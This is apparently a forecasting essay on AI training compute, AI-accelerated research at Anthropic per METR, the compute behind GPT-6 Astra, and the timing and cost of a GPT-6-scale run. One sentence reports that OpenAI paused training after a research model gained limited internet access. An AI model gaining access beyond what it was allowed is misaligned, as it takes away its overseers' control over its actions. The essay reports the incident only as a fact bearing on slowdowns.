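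The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors doubt this, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They expect the figure to rise, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

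At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. A loop of constant strength 0.56 would still multiply the progress that comes from other inputs, including compute, by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. But if growth in those inputs slowed, progress would slow by the same factor as it would without the loop. The loop would have to become much stronger to replace compute growth entirely.

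#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

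METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two years, according to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

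Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's role in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

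METR's estimate could be too high or too low. In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the acceleration. The estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

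Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

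Still, the finding deserves some weight because METR's staff had expected otherwise. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, since ideas get harder to find and progress had depended on scaling compute.

#### What a doubling would mean for the two cases

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Cunningham and his co-authors assume, doubling the pace of progress means that effective compute grows 12² = 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. With raw compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of 3-fold. For METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the required improvement in algorithms runs from 6-fold to more than 400-fold a year. These numbers are rough because the starting rates describe the industry, not Anthropic.

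If algorithms kept improving at that pace after compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 50-fold a year, faster than before AI began to help. If algorithmic progress instead slowed in proportion to compute growth, effective compute would grow 3.3-fold a year, about half that earlier pace in OOMs. AI assistance speeds up growth in either case, but the size of the slowdown still depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute.

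METR's results don't show whether algorithms would keep improving if compute growth slowed, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. AI agents that do research also need chips to run on, so an acceleration that depends on more and more agents also depends on the supply of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

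### Are chips or researchers the bottleneck?

How well AI researchers can make up for missing compute depends on how easily a lab can substitute one for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, a lab can run fewer experiments and think harder about each one. The lab needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions when σ is close to zero, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

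*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ for AI companies from changes in wages and the price of compute. The result depended on how they modelled experiments. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, their estimate of σ was about zero. The data were poor in both cases, and Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

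The version of the time-horizon model that includes researchers sets σ to 1, between these extremes. Suppose again that compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. With the paper's parameters, algorithms would keep improving at their old pace if the effective research workforce grew 2.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. Companies could plausibly achieve that with AI agents. But the workforce would have to grow about 14-fold a year to make up for the missing training compute as well and keep time horizons growing at their old pace. If σ is close to zero, no amount of labour could make up for the slower growth in compute.

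The number of agents also overstates the effective workforce, because many researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI replacing research labour, but leaves limits on training and experimental compute to future work. Models that omit these limits can't rule out a compute bottleneck.

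#### How much AI helps researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026) argued in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that AI coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

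When each researcher becomes more productive, the company's overall progress also speeds up by less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double overall progress, and says that another group's model implies about eight times. By either estimate, the doubling METR found requires a much larger productivity gain than the minimum Kwa derived, though a smaller one than the 12-fold gain staff reported. Either researchers have become several times as productive, or other causes contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

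OpenAI shows signs of a similar change. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Anthropic says its models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but are still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. That weakness matters more when compute is scarce, because a lab that can run only a few large experiments needs to pick the right ones. Cheap AI labour is most useful for trying many small experiments.

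### What each side would expect between 2027 and 2030

Both sides can expect rapid progress in 2027, because training compute will still be growing quickly. They disagree about how much of AI research will be automated by then. Zvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. In a simple model by Kwa, listed under February 2026 in METR's *Notes*, AI doesn't automate 99% of AI research and development until about 2032.

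The difference should become clearer once compute growth slows, perhaps around 2028. If progress depends on compute, time horizons will then take longer to double. At the early-2026 pace of tenfold growth a year, they double every 3.6 months. Under the proportional model, the doubling time would rise to about 6 months if compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.2-fold a year, and to 15 months if it fell to 1.4-fold. Researchers would still find better algorithms, but fewer each year, and many of these would need larger training runs than companies could afford.

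If AI research can replace growth in compute, progress should stay at least as fast as in 2024 and 2025 even while chip supplies grow slowly. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Forecasters were more cautious in an August 2025 METR study. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's range for October 2026 already includes a threefold acceleration at Anthropic.

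Algorithmic progress could also speed up only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency only doubles, and then the other step limits progress. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, software that uses chips at 50% of their potential can only get twice as efficient. AI can most easily speed up work that has quick tests requiring little compute, so the speedup could look lasting through 2027 and then fade just as compute growth slowed.

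The evidence suggests that algorithms will keep improving at least as fast as before for the next year or so, since AI is already helping and METR found nothing about to stop the improvement. The evidence for 2029 and 2030 is much weaker, because no leading developer has yet had to keep improving its models while its compute grew only 1.4-fold a year.

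## Will a GPT-6-scale system arrive within three or four years?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than three years after the *AI Timelines* dialogue, but the model probably used about 50 times as much training compute as GPT-4. A GPT-6-scale system would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, or about 200 times as much as Astra. Whether that increase takes three or four years or much longer depends mostly on how long companies can keep enlarging their training runs at the recent pace.

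### How much compute did GPT-6 Astra use?

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions major investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning without giving amounts. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said at a press briefing that Astra was the first model the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate, its data centre project. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but would not discuss the model's size or design.

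According to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, OpenAI did not name the type of chip it used, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote three days after the launch that Astra was trained on about 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72". That is the name of a rack holding 72 chips, so Soha and PC Gamer both took Huang to mean 100,000 racks. He almost certainly meant 100,000 chips, because a rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate 100,000 racks would need 14 GW, and the largest AI data centre in operation has about 1 GW.

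Infobae reports that training took 90 to 120 days, though it gives no source for this. With a typical utilisation of 40%, the total is

100,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 90 to 120 days ≈ 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP

OpenAI gave only the number of chips, and the other inputs are assumptions. The total falls to 6e26 FLOP with 30% utilisation and a 90-day run, and is 1.3e27 with 50% utilisation and a 120-day run. Arithmetic precision is a larger uncertainty. The speed of 2.5e15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit operations, and a Blackwell chip does twice as many in 8-bit, which would raise the upper figure to 2.6e27. The figure of 100,000 chips is for pretraining, so reinforcement learning would add to the total, and could double it if OpenAI used as much compute for it as for pretraining.

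The length of the training run is hard to check. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so OpenAI was still adding new training data about five months before the release. That is consistent with a run of three or four months, but also with a longer one that began earlier.

Other estimates are similar. The New York Times figure is nearly 1e27 FLOP, and a comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* also uses 1e27 for pretraining this generation of models. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives 1.3e27 for the largest models of 2026, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and different hardware. 1e27 FLOP is therefore a reasonable central estimate, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

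Under the old GPT numbering, Astra's compute would put it in the GPT-5 generation. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of the earlier GPT models. By the convention that each generation uses a hundred times more compute than the last, GPT-5 scale is 2e27 FLOP, and Astra reached about half of that.

### How long would a 200-fold increase take?

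The growth rate between GPT-4 and Astra depends slightly on the dates used for the two models. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays a post's claim that GPT-4's training ended on 8 August 2022. If Astra's training ended around the middle of 2026, compute grew 50-fold in about four years, or 2.7-fold a year. Measured from release to release, it grew 3.1-fold a year.

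The table shows how long another 200-fold increase would take at these rates and at others from earlier sections, starting from Astra's release.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Largest language models since 2020 | 3.3 | End of 2029 |
| 3.55× | Nesov's trend for training systems, 2022–2026 | 4.2 | Late 2030 |
| 3.1× | GPT-4 to Astra, by release date | 4.7 | Spring 2031 |
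| 2.7× | GPT-4 to Astra, by end of training | 5.3 | Start of 2032 |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 5.8 | Mid-2032 |
| 1.4× | Flat spending | 15.7 | 2042 |

The uncertainty about Astra's compute matters less than the assumed growth rate. If Astra used twice as much compute as estimated, the wait would be five months shorter at fivefold growth and nine months shorter at 2.5-fold growth. The difference reaches two years only if spending stays flat.

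Training a GPT-6-scale system by the end of 2029 would require compute to grow 4.9-fold a year, while doing so by the end of 2030 would require 3.4-fold growth a year. Both rates are faster than the average between GPT-4 and Astra. That average may be too low a guide to future growth, because it includes the lull around GPT-5. Some estimates imply faster growth from GPT-4.5 to Astra, but the estimates vary too much to settle the question. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as Karpathy believed, compute grew 2.9-fold a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra. Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 implies growth of about sixfold a year.

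Huang also says in his post that 400,000 Nvidia chips will soon come online. Infobae describes these as the hardware for OpenAI's next training run, which would be four times the size of Astra's. It calculates that the chips would need about 1.2 GW, including cooling, and could fill the whole Texas site. At the same utilisation and run length as before, they could deliver 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP, or up to 8e27 in 8-bit arithmetic. Nobody has announced a start date. A run of 4e27 FLOP in late 2027 would still be 50 times smaller than a GPT-6-scale run. Closing that gap would take until early 2030 if compute grew fivefold a year, or early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold.

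### What would the run cost?

Part of the 200-fold increase will come from new chips. Nesov puts the speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, at 1.75e16 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is seven times Blackwell's 16-bit speed. If OpenAI trained Astra in 16-bit, then after a switch to Rubin and 8-bit, the remaining factor of about 29 would have to come from using more chips or running them for longer. A four-month run of 2e29 FLOP would take about 2.8 million Rubin chips.

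The sevenfold gain comes partly from counting an 8-bit operation the same as a more precise 16-bit one. On Nesov's figures, Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while earlier Nvidia chips were only twice as fast. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell. Companies could therefore reach 2e29 FLOP sooner, but with less benefit than earlier models got from the same increase.

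In April 2025, Nesov estimated that a system able to do 2e29 FLOP in four months of 2028 would cost about $360 billion. He assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30,000 of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra racks, at $12 million each including the rest of the system. Those racks would draw 18 GW. With his newer figures for 8-bit training, the system would need only about 9.5 GW. But his later estimates imply a cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, twice as much as before, so the total is still around $380 billion. Extending the run to seven months would reduce the cost to about $215 billion.

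A four-month run would use a twelfth of the system's four-year life, so its share of the cost would be about $30 billion. Extrapolating from Astra's cost gives a similar figure. Infobae estimates that Astra's run cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, a run with 200 times as much compute at the end of 2029 would cost about 54 times as much, or $27 billion to $54 billion.

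Astra's run took 1% to 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of about $108 billion a year on compute until the end of 2030, so a GPT-6-scale run in late 2029 would take between a quarter and a half of an annual budget that size. A company with customers to serve is unlikely to spend that much on a single final run, especially when experiments take up most research compute.

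Budgets could grow beyond what companies have committed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending has risen from $433 million in 2023 to a current rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, so the growth has to slow before then. If one company were spending $300 billion a year on compute by late 2029, a GPT-6-scale run would take 9% to 18% of that budget, which is much easier to imagine.

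Waiting also makes the run cheaper. By mid-2032, the same 2e29 FLOP would cost $10 billion to $20 billion if chips kept improving at the recent rate. A company that was not afraid of falling behind would have good reason to wait.

### How do better algorithms change the answer?

Astra is much closer to GPT-6 under the convention based on effective compute, which puts GPT-6 at 250,000 times GPT-4. If algorithms improved threefold a year during the four years between GPT-4's training run and Astra's, they multiplied Astra's effective compute by 3^4 = 81. Together with the 50-fold increase in raw compute, this puts Astra at about 4,000 times GPT-4, so GPT-6 would need about 62 times Astra's effective compute.

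The lowest frontier estimate in the previous section is that algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, Astra would be at about 330 times GPT-4, and the remaining increase would be more than 760-fold. The table assumes that each rate continues.

| Growth in raw compute per year | Years to 2e29 FLOP | Years to effective GPT-6, algorithms 3× | Years to effective GPT-6, algorithms 1.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
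| 5× | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 3.55× | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 2.5× | 5.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 1.4× | 15.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a system with GPT-6-scale effective compute arrives between early 2028 and mid-2029, even if growth in raw compute falls immediately to 1.4-fold a year. That slow-growth case assumes that algorithms keep improving just as fast when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the wait would be about seven years instead of three.

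The answer also depends on the target. If the target is only 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, Astra is already within a factor of about 2.5 of it, and a few months of growth could close the gap.

Nesov has argued against relying on effective compute for forecasts that span so many orders of magnitude, because many improvements help only with particular abilities or depend on data that runs out at larger scales. He thinks the improvements that still work at those scales add perhaps 1.5-fold a year, which is close to the last column of the table.

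Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* shows how this could happen. He expects the raw pretraining compute of the largest models to grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028. Making the models sparser should double the benefit, to 30-fold, but they will have less than a quarter of the unique data they need, so he guesses that effective compute will grow about 20-fold. From 2028 to 2031, he expects raw compute to grow another 11-fold, but sparsity adds nothing further and the data shortage gets worse. He expects this second step to be about 1.5 times smaller than the first on a logarithmic scale, which would be roughly a sevenfold increase in effective compute. Nesov acknowledges that these figures leave out sudden algorithmic advances. They suggest that the last stretch to 2e29 FLOP may improve models less than the growth in raw compute implies.

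### What have forecasters predicted?

Forecasts of raw compute from the past three years mostly put a 2e29 FLOP run in the early 2030s.

| Forecast | Made in | Training compute | When a run reaches 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, in *AI Timelines* | 2023 | 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years | Late 2028 to late 2033 |
| Epoch AI's analysis of physical limits | 2024 | 2e29 FLOP probably feasible | By 2030, if someone pays |
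| *AI in 2030* | 2025 | About 1e29 FLOP by 2030 | Around 2031, on trend |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | 5e28 FLOP in 2028, then 1.4-fold growth | 2032 |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | 2026 | 2.2e29 FLOP in 2031 | 2031 |

Erdil's range has held up well so far. Starting from Astra's level, companies would have to increase compute 2.9-fold a year to reach 1e28 FLOP by late 2028, or 2.6-fold a year to reach 1e30 by late 2033. Both rates are close to the average since GPT-4.

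Nesov's newest forecast is the most detailed. It starts from the power a leading company could devote to one pretraining run and assumes three months of training at 40% utilisation.

| Model year | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 |

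The 2027 row fits Huang's announcement, because Nesov's example of a 1 GW system is OpenAI's Texas site with 400,000 Blackwell chips. The big jump in 2029 comes from the switch to Rubin. Growth then almost stops for a year, since the 2030 model uses the same kind of chip with only 2 GW more power.

After 2027, the forecast depends on companies using a larger share of their computing for pretraining. Nesov expects a leading company to have about 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030, and to use a quarter to a third of that capacity for its largest run. If the share stayed at around a tenth, as it probably was for Astra, the 2031 run would use only 4 GW and reach about 8e28 FLOP. At the 2.2-fold growth Nesov projects for those years, a GPT-6-scale system would arrive around the second half of 2032.

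In 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, gave a far lower estimate than Nesov. Todd wrote that companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on clusters able to train a GPT-6-sized model in 2028, and Nesov replied with his $360 billion estimate. Todd explained that he was counting 500-fold increases in effective compute, and estimated that the GPT-6 training run would cost $6 billion in 2028.

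The two estimates differ 60-fold, partly because Nesov's is the price of a whole training system and Todd's is the price of one run. If a run takes up a twelfth of the system's life, this accounts for a factor of 12. Todd's definition of GPT-6 also requires less raw compute. With threefold algorithmic progress, an effective GPT-6 would need only about 1.2e28 FLOP by early 2028, a seventeenth of 2e29. Together these differences are more than enough to explain the gap. Nesov and Todd could therefore agree about how many chips a company will have in 2028 and still disagree about whether it can train GPT-6.

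### Could a company run such a model?

A company also needs hardware that can run the finished model quickly. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Nesov considers a very large model split across N racks, which work on it one after another, with half of their memory holding parameters. The time for one pass through the model is then at least

time = (N + 1) / 2 × time to read a chip's full memory

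Nesov allows 37.5 milliseconds for a pass, which corresponds to 80 tokens a second if predicting several tokens at once triples the speed. The current Blackwell racks take 24 to 36 milliseconds to read their full memory, so a model can use at most one or two of them and have at most about 27 trillion parameters. Rubin's faster memory allows four racks. He estimates that the large Rubin Ultra racks expected to be in wide use in 2028 could run models with up to 442 trillion parameters, and the systems of 2029 models with 1.7 quadrillion.

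Nesov's 2.2e29 FLOP model would have 1.4 quadrillion parameters, with one in 30 active for each token. It would fit on 2029 hardware but not on 2028 hardware. A company that wanted a model sooner could choose a less sparse design. By the same rules, a 2e29 FLOP model with one in eight parameters active would have about 420 trillion parameters, which just fits within the 2028 limit. Serving hardware therefore makes a very early GPT-6-scale model awkward but doesn't rule it out. The 2028 limit could last longer if the new racks are late, and one commenter on Nesov's post mentioned a report that they had been delayed again.

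Price may be a bigger problem. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra. Nesov estimates that a 2028 model trained with 2e28 FLOP might cost $33 per million, even though it would run on cheaper hardware. His 2031 model has six times as many active parameters as the 2028 model. Customers would pay for it only if they found it much more useful than smaller models. Otherwise, the developer would have to use it mainly to train smaller models.

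### Could companies or governments slow it down on purpose?

The dates so far assume that developers build the largest systems they can afford. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI down by more than a year, though he hoped they would slow it by several. Cotra expected the usual delays for an important technology in which many people have a stake. She thought regulation and worries about bad publicity were more likely to cause them than a concerted effort to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Erdil also thought such factors could matter, but preferred to allow for unknown delays in general.

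OpenAI has since slowed down several times over safety. It delayed Astra's release for more testing because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

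The two training pauses add up to about 25 days. Losing that much time every year would lengthen a 3.3-year wait to about 3.5 years. This probably overstates the effect on the largest runs, because construction continues and chips keep arriving during a pause, so the company can start a larger run when training resumes than it could have before. If the supply of chips determines when a GPT-6-scale system arrives, pauses of a few weeks hardly matter.

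Longer or broader measures could matter a lot more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that Astra came out amid calls for an industry slowdown and more government oversight, and some heads of AI companies have said they would prefer a slower pace. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors, so these statements are weak evidence that any company will slow down. A legal limit on the size of training runs could delay GPT-6 scale for as long as the limit lasted. Widespread bans on new data centres could do the same, and would also leave companies with fewer chips when the bans ended.

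### A range of dates

A GPT-6-scale system could plausibly arrive around the end of 2029 at the earliest. That would require training compute to grow fivefold every year from Astra onward, and a company willing to spend perhaps $27 billion to $54 billion on one run. The company would also need more than twice the power of the largest site now planned.

Training compute is more likely to grow fast for two more years and then more slowly. If it grows 3.55-fold a year until the end of 2028, it will reach about 1.9e28 FLOP, nearly the same as Nesov's forecast for that year. If it then grows 2.2-fold a year, it will reach 2e29 FLOP around the end of 2031.

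The late end of the range assumes the same start, but with flat spending after 2028. Compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, so the remaining tenfold increase takes seven years, until about the end of 2035. The 2042 date in the first table is much less likely because it assumes growth slows immediately, even though companies have already ordered the hardware for larger runs.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is therefore possible within four years but less likely than not. The best guess is 2031 or 2032. For a company to reach it by 2030, AI revenue would probably have to grow enough that a run costing tens of billions of dollars would be a modest part of the company's budget.

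## How much time does fast growth leave for engineering work?

If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers have about 17 months to get the most out of models at one scale before the largest training run is ten times bigger. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, they have almost seven years. Engineers need this time because a bigger training run doesn't produce a useful system by itself. They still have to debug the model, connect it to tools, train it for particular jobs and fit it into the way people work. Forecasters often call this work "schlep".

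Up to a point, a developer can choose between scale and engineering. If a model is bad at learning from its own experience, the developer can train a larger model that learns better. It can also keep the same model, prompt it to write down the lessons of each task, and build a memory that retrieves these notes later. Cotra described the second approach in *AI Timelines* as one way to get transformative AI without human-like learning.

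Each OOM of raw compute takes ln 10 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor.

| Growth per year | Years per OOM | Growth in the largest run over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.4 | 125× |
| 3.55× | 1.8 | 45× |
| 2.5× | 2.5 | 16× |
| 2.2× | 2.9 | 11× |
| 1.4× | 6.8 | 2.7× |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, engineers who spend three years perfecting a system around one model will then be competing with models trained on 125 times as much compute. Many of their workarounds may no longer be needed. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, the newest models will have had less than three times as much compute, so most of the engineers' work will probably still be useful.

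Each engineering success also saves more time when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 could replace a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of that size saves 1.4 years of waiting for larger systems if compute grows fivefold a year, but 6.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year. If companies could still afford the engineers after a slowdown, they would therefore have good reason to shift effort from scaling to engineering.

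The increase in engineering time will probably be smaller than the fivefold difference between these extremes. If annual growth falls from 3.55-fold to 2.2-fold after 2028, engineers will have about 60% more time at each scale.

### Scale and tinkering in the 2023 dialogue

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on the basic approach, a large language model trained mostly on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering. Cotra expected to need more of both, partly because models were weak at in-context learning, which is learning something new from the prompt without further training. She thought people had overrated GPT-3's ability to do this. Given a few examples of English translated into French, GPT-3 only had to identify the task as translation, because it had already learned both languages. GPT-4 could learn some new games, but agents built on language models still failed at practical jobs such as setting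 up a Bitcoin wallet.

She also worried about robustness, the ability to cope with strange or hostile inputs, and compared the problem to self-driving cars. Five to ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare situations. But the vision models had to get a fair amount bigger, and the cars needed a lot more tinkering, before they started to become viable.

Kokotajlo replied that AI agents could make mistakes as long as they noticed and recovered from them. But he admitted he had underestimated the engineering. He had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically take the fastest route to advanced AI, and none had. He still thought this would add only a few years and wouldn't double the number of orders of magnitude required. For the next five years, he said, the bottleneck might be engineering and the companies' conviction instead of compute,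 which he found a bit scary.

Kokotajlo also expected AI to do much of the engineering. Once a system could work as a remote engineer, it could help fix its own remaining problems. AI companies would benefit first, because an internal tool doesn't have to work for the general public. He thought his own team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with AI engineers.

Cotra thought a tenfold speedup would be hard to achieve, because each half-step between GPT generations had taken hard work on many problems, such as handling long texts efficiently and splitting a model across many chips without leaving them idle. She expected a system that looked like an engineer to bring a smaller speedup at first. The speedup would grow as companies built the system into their work and then changed the work to suit it.

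### Do delays add to a forecast or multiply it?

Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for Hofstadter's law, the principle that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo suspected they disagreed about how to apply it. He would add about three years to a forecast, whereas Cotra and Erdil seemed to multiply the whole forecast by some factor. The reply was that multiplying is the right default for any forecast, and that adding needs a strong reason specific to the field.

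Kokotajlo's reason was that Hofstadter's law mostly describes the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take. It applies to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, but not to forecasts that extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, to allow for unexpected problems. He argued that early dates for transformative AI look more like plans and later dates look more like trends, so he multiplied the wait only for the early dates. He could easily imagine transformative AI arriving in 2025, so he doubled the two-year wait and got 2027. Adding another 15 years seemed very implausible to him.

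The choice of method matters little for short forecasts. Adding three years to a four-year forecast gives seven years, and doubling it gives eight. For a 13-year forecast like Cotra's, adding three years gives 16 and doubling gives 26.

Compute growth gives some support to both methods. During a three-year delay at fivefold growth, developers train much larger models, which may solve some of the problems that caused the delay. After a slowdown, engineers have to solve more of those problems themselves, so delays can build on one another. A fixed allowance therefore makes more sense for dates before a slowdown than for dates after it.

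### Why progress trails compute

A slowdown in compute growth might take two or three years to affect AI progress noticeably. In a reply under *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter argues that companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, because they have to build the infrastructure, find the data and avoid mistakes that ruin the run. Algorithmic progress also continues for a while on the same chips before it reaches diminishing returns. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter would expect AI progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

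The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff. One reason they gave was that companies could make better use of what they had if they weren't constantly expanding. The decline is faster in the time-horizon model by Whitfill and his co-authors, where the rate almost halves within a year of a slowdown.

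If the commenter is right and growth in compute slows at the end of 2028, AI will keep improving at close to its old pace until about 2031. People could easily mistake this continued progress for proof that compute no longer matters. At 3.55-fold growth a year, compute increases 13- to 45-fold in two to three years, so developers could enter the slowdown with more than a tenfold increase in compute that they hadn't yet learned to use well. That is probably an upper estimate, because part of the lag comes from algorithms.

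Training runs grew slowly in the lull after GPT-4, so if progress lags their growth by two or three years, we would expect slow progress around 2026. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic instead. This is only weak evidence against such a lag, because companies kept adding compute for experiments and reinforcement learning during the lull. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by Kokotajlo and two others, one of the three also mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could have made progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

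Faster engineers can't remove all of the lag, because a company benefits fully from a new training method only after it has trained a model with it, and a large run takes months. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors added this delay to their forecasting model, it predicted a somewhat slower takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing people.

### How much can engineers get from one base model?

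If compute grows slowly, developers will have to keep improving models of roughly the same size. How well this works depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it better at using the ones it has.

Nesov's evidence in 2025 supported the second answer. He cited a study in which a model trained on only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning performed about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that needs so few examples must already have most of the ability. In the study where the original models overtook the trained ones after enough attempts, more training did not delay the crossover and, if anything, made it happen after fewer attempts.

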